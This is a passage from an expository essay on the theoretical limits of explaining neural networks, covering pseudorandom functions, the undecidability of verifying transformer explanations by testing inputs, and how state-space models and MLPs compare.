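The Diffie–Hellman assumption is less certain than it was. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The Diffie–Hellman assumption and the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which supports a similar pseudorandom function, belong to the older cryptography that those standards are meant to replace. The companies didn't say whether either is affected.

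Cryptographers have also built pseudorandom functions from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A version that uses lattices with extra algebraic structure fits in TC0. Anthropic has published quantum algorithms for certain structured lattices of extremely high degree, but they don't break any system in use (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). That is less reassuring here, because claims about TC0 cover inputs of unlimited size. Still, the algorithms need a quantum computer, so they don't show that ordinary computers could distinguish these functions from random ones.

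If all these assumptions failed, the sceptic could no longer use them to argue that some explanations are hard to find. The short description with the key exists whether or not the assumptions hold.

### Checking an explanation on every input

Suppose someone proposes a program as an exact explanation of a transformer's outputs on texts of any length. We would like a length $N$ such that, if the program and the transformer agree on every text of up to $N$ tokens, they agree on all texts.

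*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate such an $N$ for certain idealised transformers, even ones with only two layers. These transformers round their numbers to a fixed number of bits except inside attention, where precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a head can average accurately over a text of any length. These transformers compute exactly what C-RASP programs compute.

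The proof relies on the fact that a computable $N$ exists only if an algorithm can decide whether any two of these networks are equivalent. With $N$ in hand, the algorithm would just test every text up to that length. Yang and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists by turning equations into networks. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. A string can represent a candidate solution by how often each letter occurs. For example,

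$$\texttt{xxx\;zzzy\;ZZZY\;zzzy\;ZZZY}$$

represents 3 × 2 = 6, because it has three x's, two y's and six z's. The network checks this by comparing running totals. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y the z's and Z's must be level. By combining checks like this, one can build a network that accepts a string only if it represents a solution to a chosen equation. That network rejects every string exactly when the equation has no solution, so no algorithm can always tell whether "it rejects everything" is a correct explanation.

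Testing longer and longer texts will eventually refute a wrong explanation, but may never confirm a correct one. Nobody can calculate in advance how long a refutation will take. For any consistent system of mathematical axioms strong enough to check these computations, there is some network that rejects every string, but the axioms can't prove that it does. Otherwise, an algorithm could settle this undecidable question for every network by alternating between testing strings and searching for a proof.

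So a three-word explanation can be exactly right but impossible to prove. We can still understand the network, though. "It checks whether the string represents a solution to this equation" is a short causal account of how it works, and someone can know that without knowing whether the equation has a solution.

With lower precision the problem becomes decidable. If the network also rounds to a fixed number of bits inside attention, Yang and colleagues prove that $N$ is at most exponential in a polynomial of the network's precision, width and depth, and that an exponential length is sometimes necessary. A network with $p$ bits of precision can be built to accept only strings with at least $2^p$ a's. With 16 bits, it would appear to reject everything until someone tried a string of at least 65,536 letters. Testing every string up to that length is infeasible, since even with a two-letter alphabet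 there are more than $2^{65{,}536}$ of them.

Real models have a maximum input length, so these questions are decidable for them, but there are still too many inputs to check in practice. GPT-2 accepts about $10^{4814}$ different texts of 1,024 tokens. A proof that uses the network's structure can avoid testing inputs one by one, as Gross and colleagues showed for transformers that find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a method that always works at GPT-2's scale.

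Allowing a small error rate helps much more. If an explanation only has to agree with the network on 99% of ordinary texts, finding no disagreement on 299 randomly chosen texts gives 95% confidence that it does, whatever the network's size. The undecidability result therefore supports an impossibility theorem only if $D$ contains texts of every length, ε is zero, and the theorem is about verifying explanations rather than whether they exist.

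### MLPs and state-space models

These results depend on little that is specific to transformers. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes that Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers a much more general class of networks. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits, though they call this speculative.

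State-space models are a good test. They read a text in order and keep a running memory, but update it in a way that computers can parallelise. In the simplest kind, each entry of the memory follows

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,x_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a^{n-t}\,b\,x_t$$

if the memory starts at zero. This is a weighted sum over all positions, like the output of an attention head, and threshold circuits can compute it in a fixed number of levels at logarithmic precision. An older recurrent network can apply a new shuffle to its memory at every token, so it can track the five cups without writing anything down. The TC0 limit therefore does distinguish transformers from some other networks, but it makes transformers the simpler ones.

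An MLP is even closer to a threshold circuit, because a neuron that fires when a weighted sum passes some level is a threshold gate. MLPs of fixed depth can therefore compute pseudorandom functions too. The undecidability result doesn't apply to MLPs, because an MLP takes inputs of one fixed size and, at finite precision, has only finitely many possible inputs. It does apply to stacked state-space layers whose precision grows with the length of the text. Setting $a = 1$ makes a memory entry a running total, and the equation-checking network needs only running totals. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether two ordinary computer programs always give the same output.
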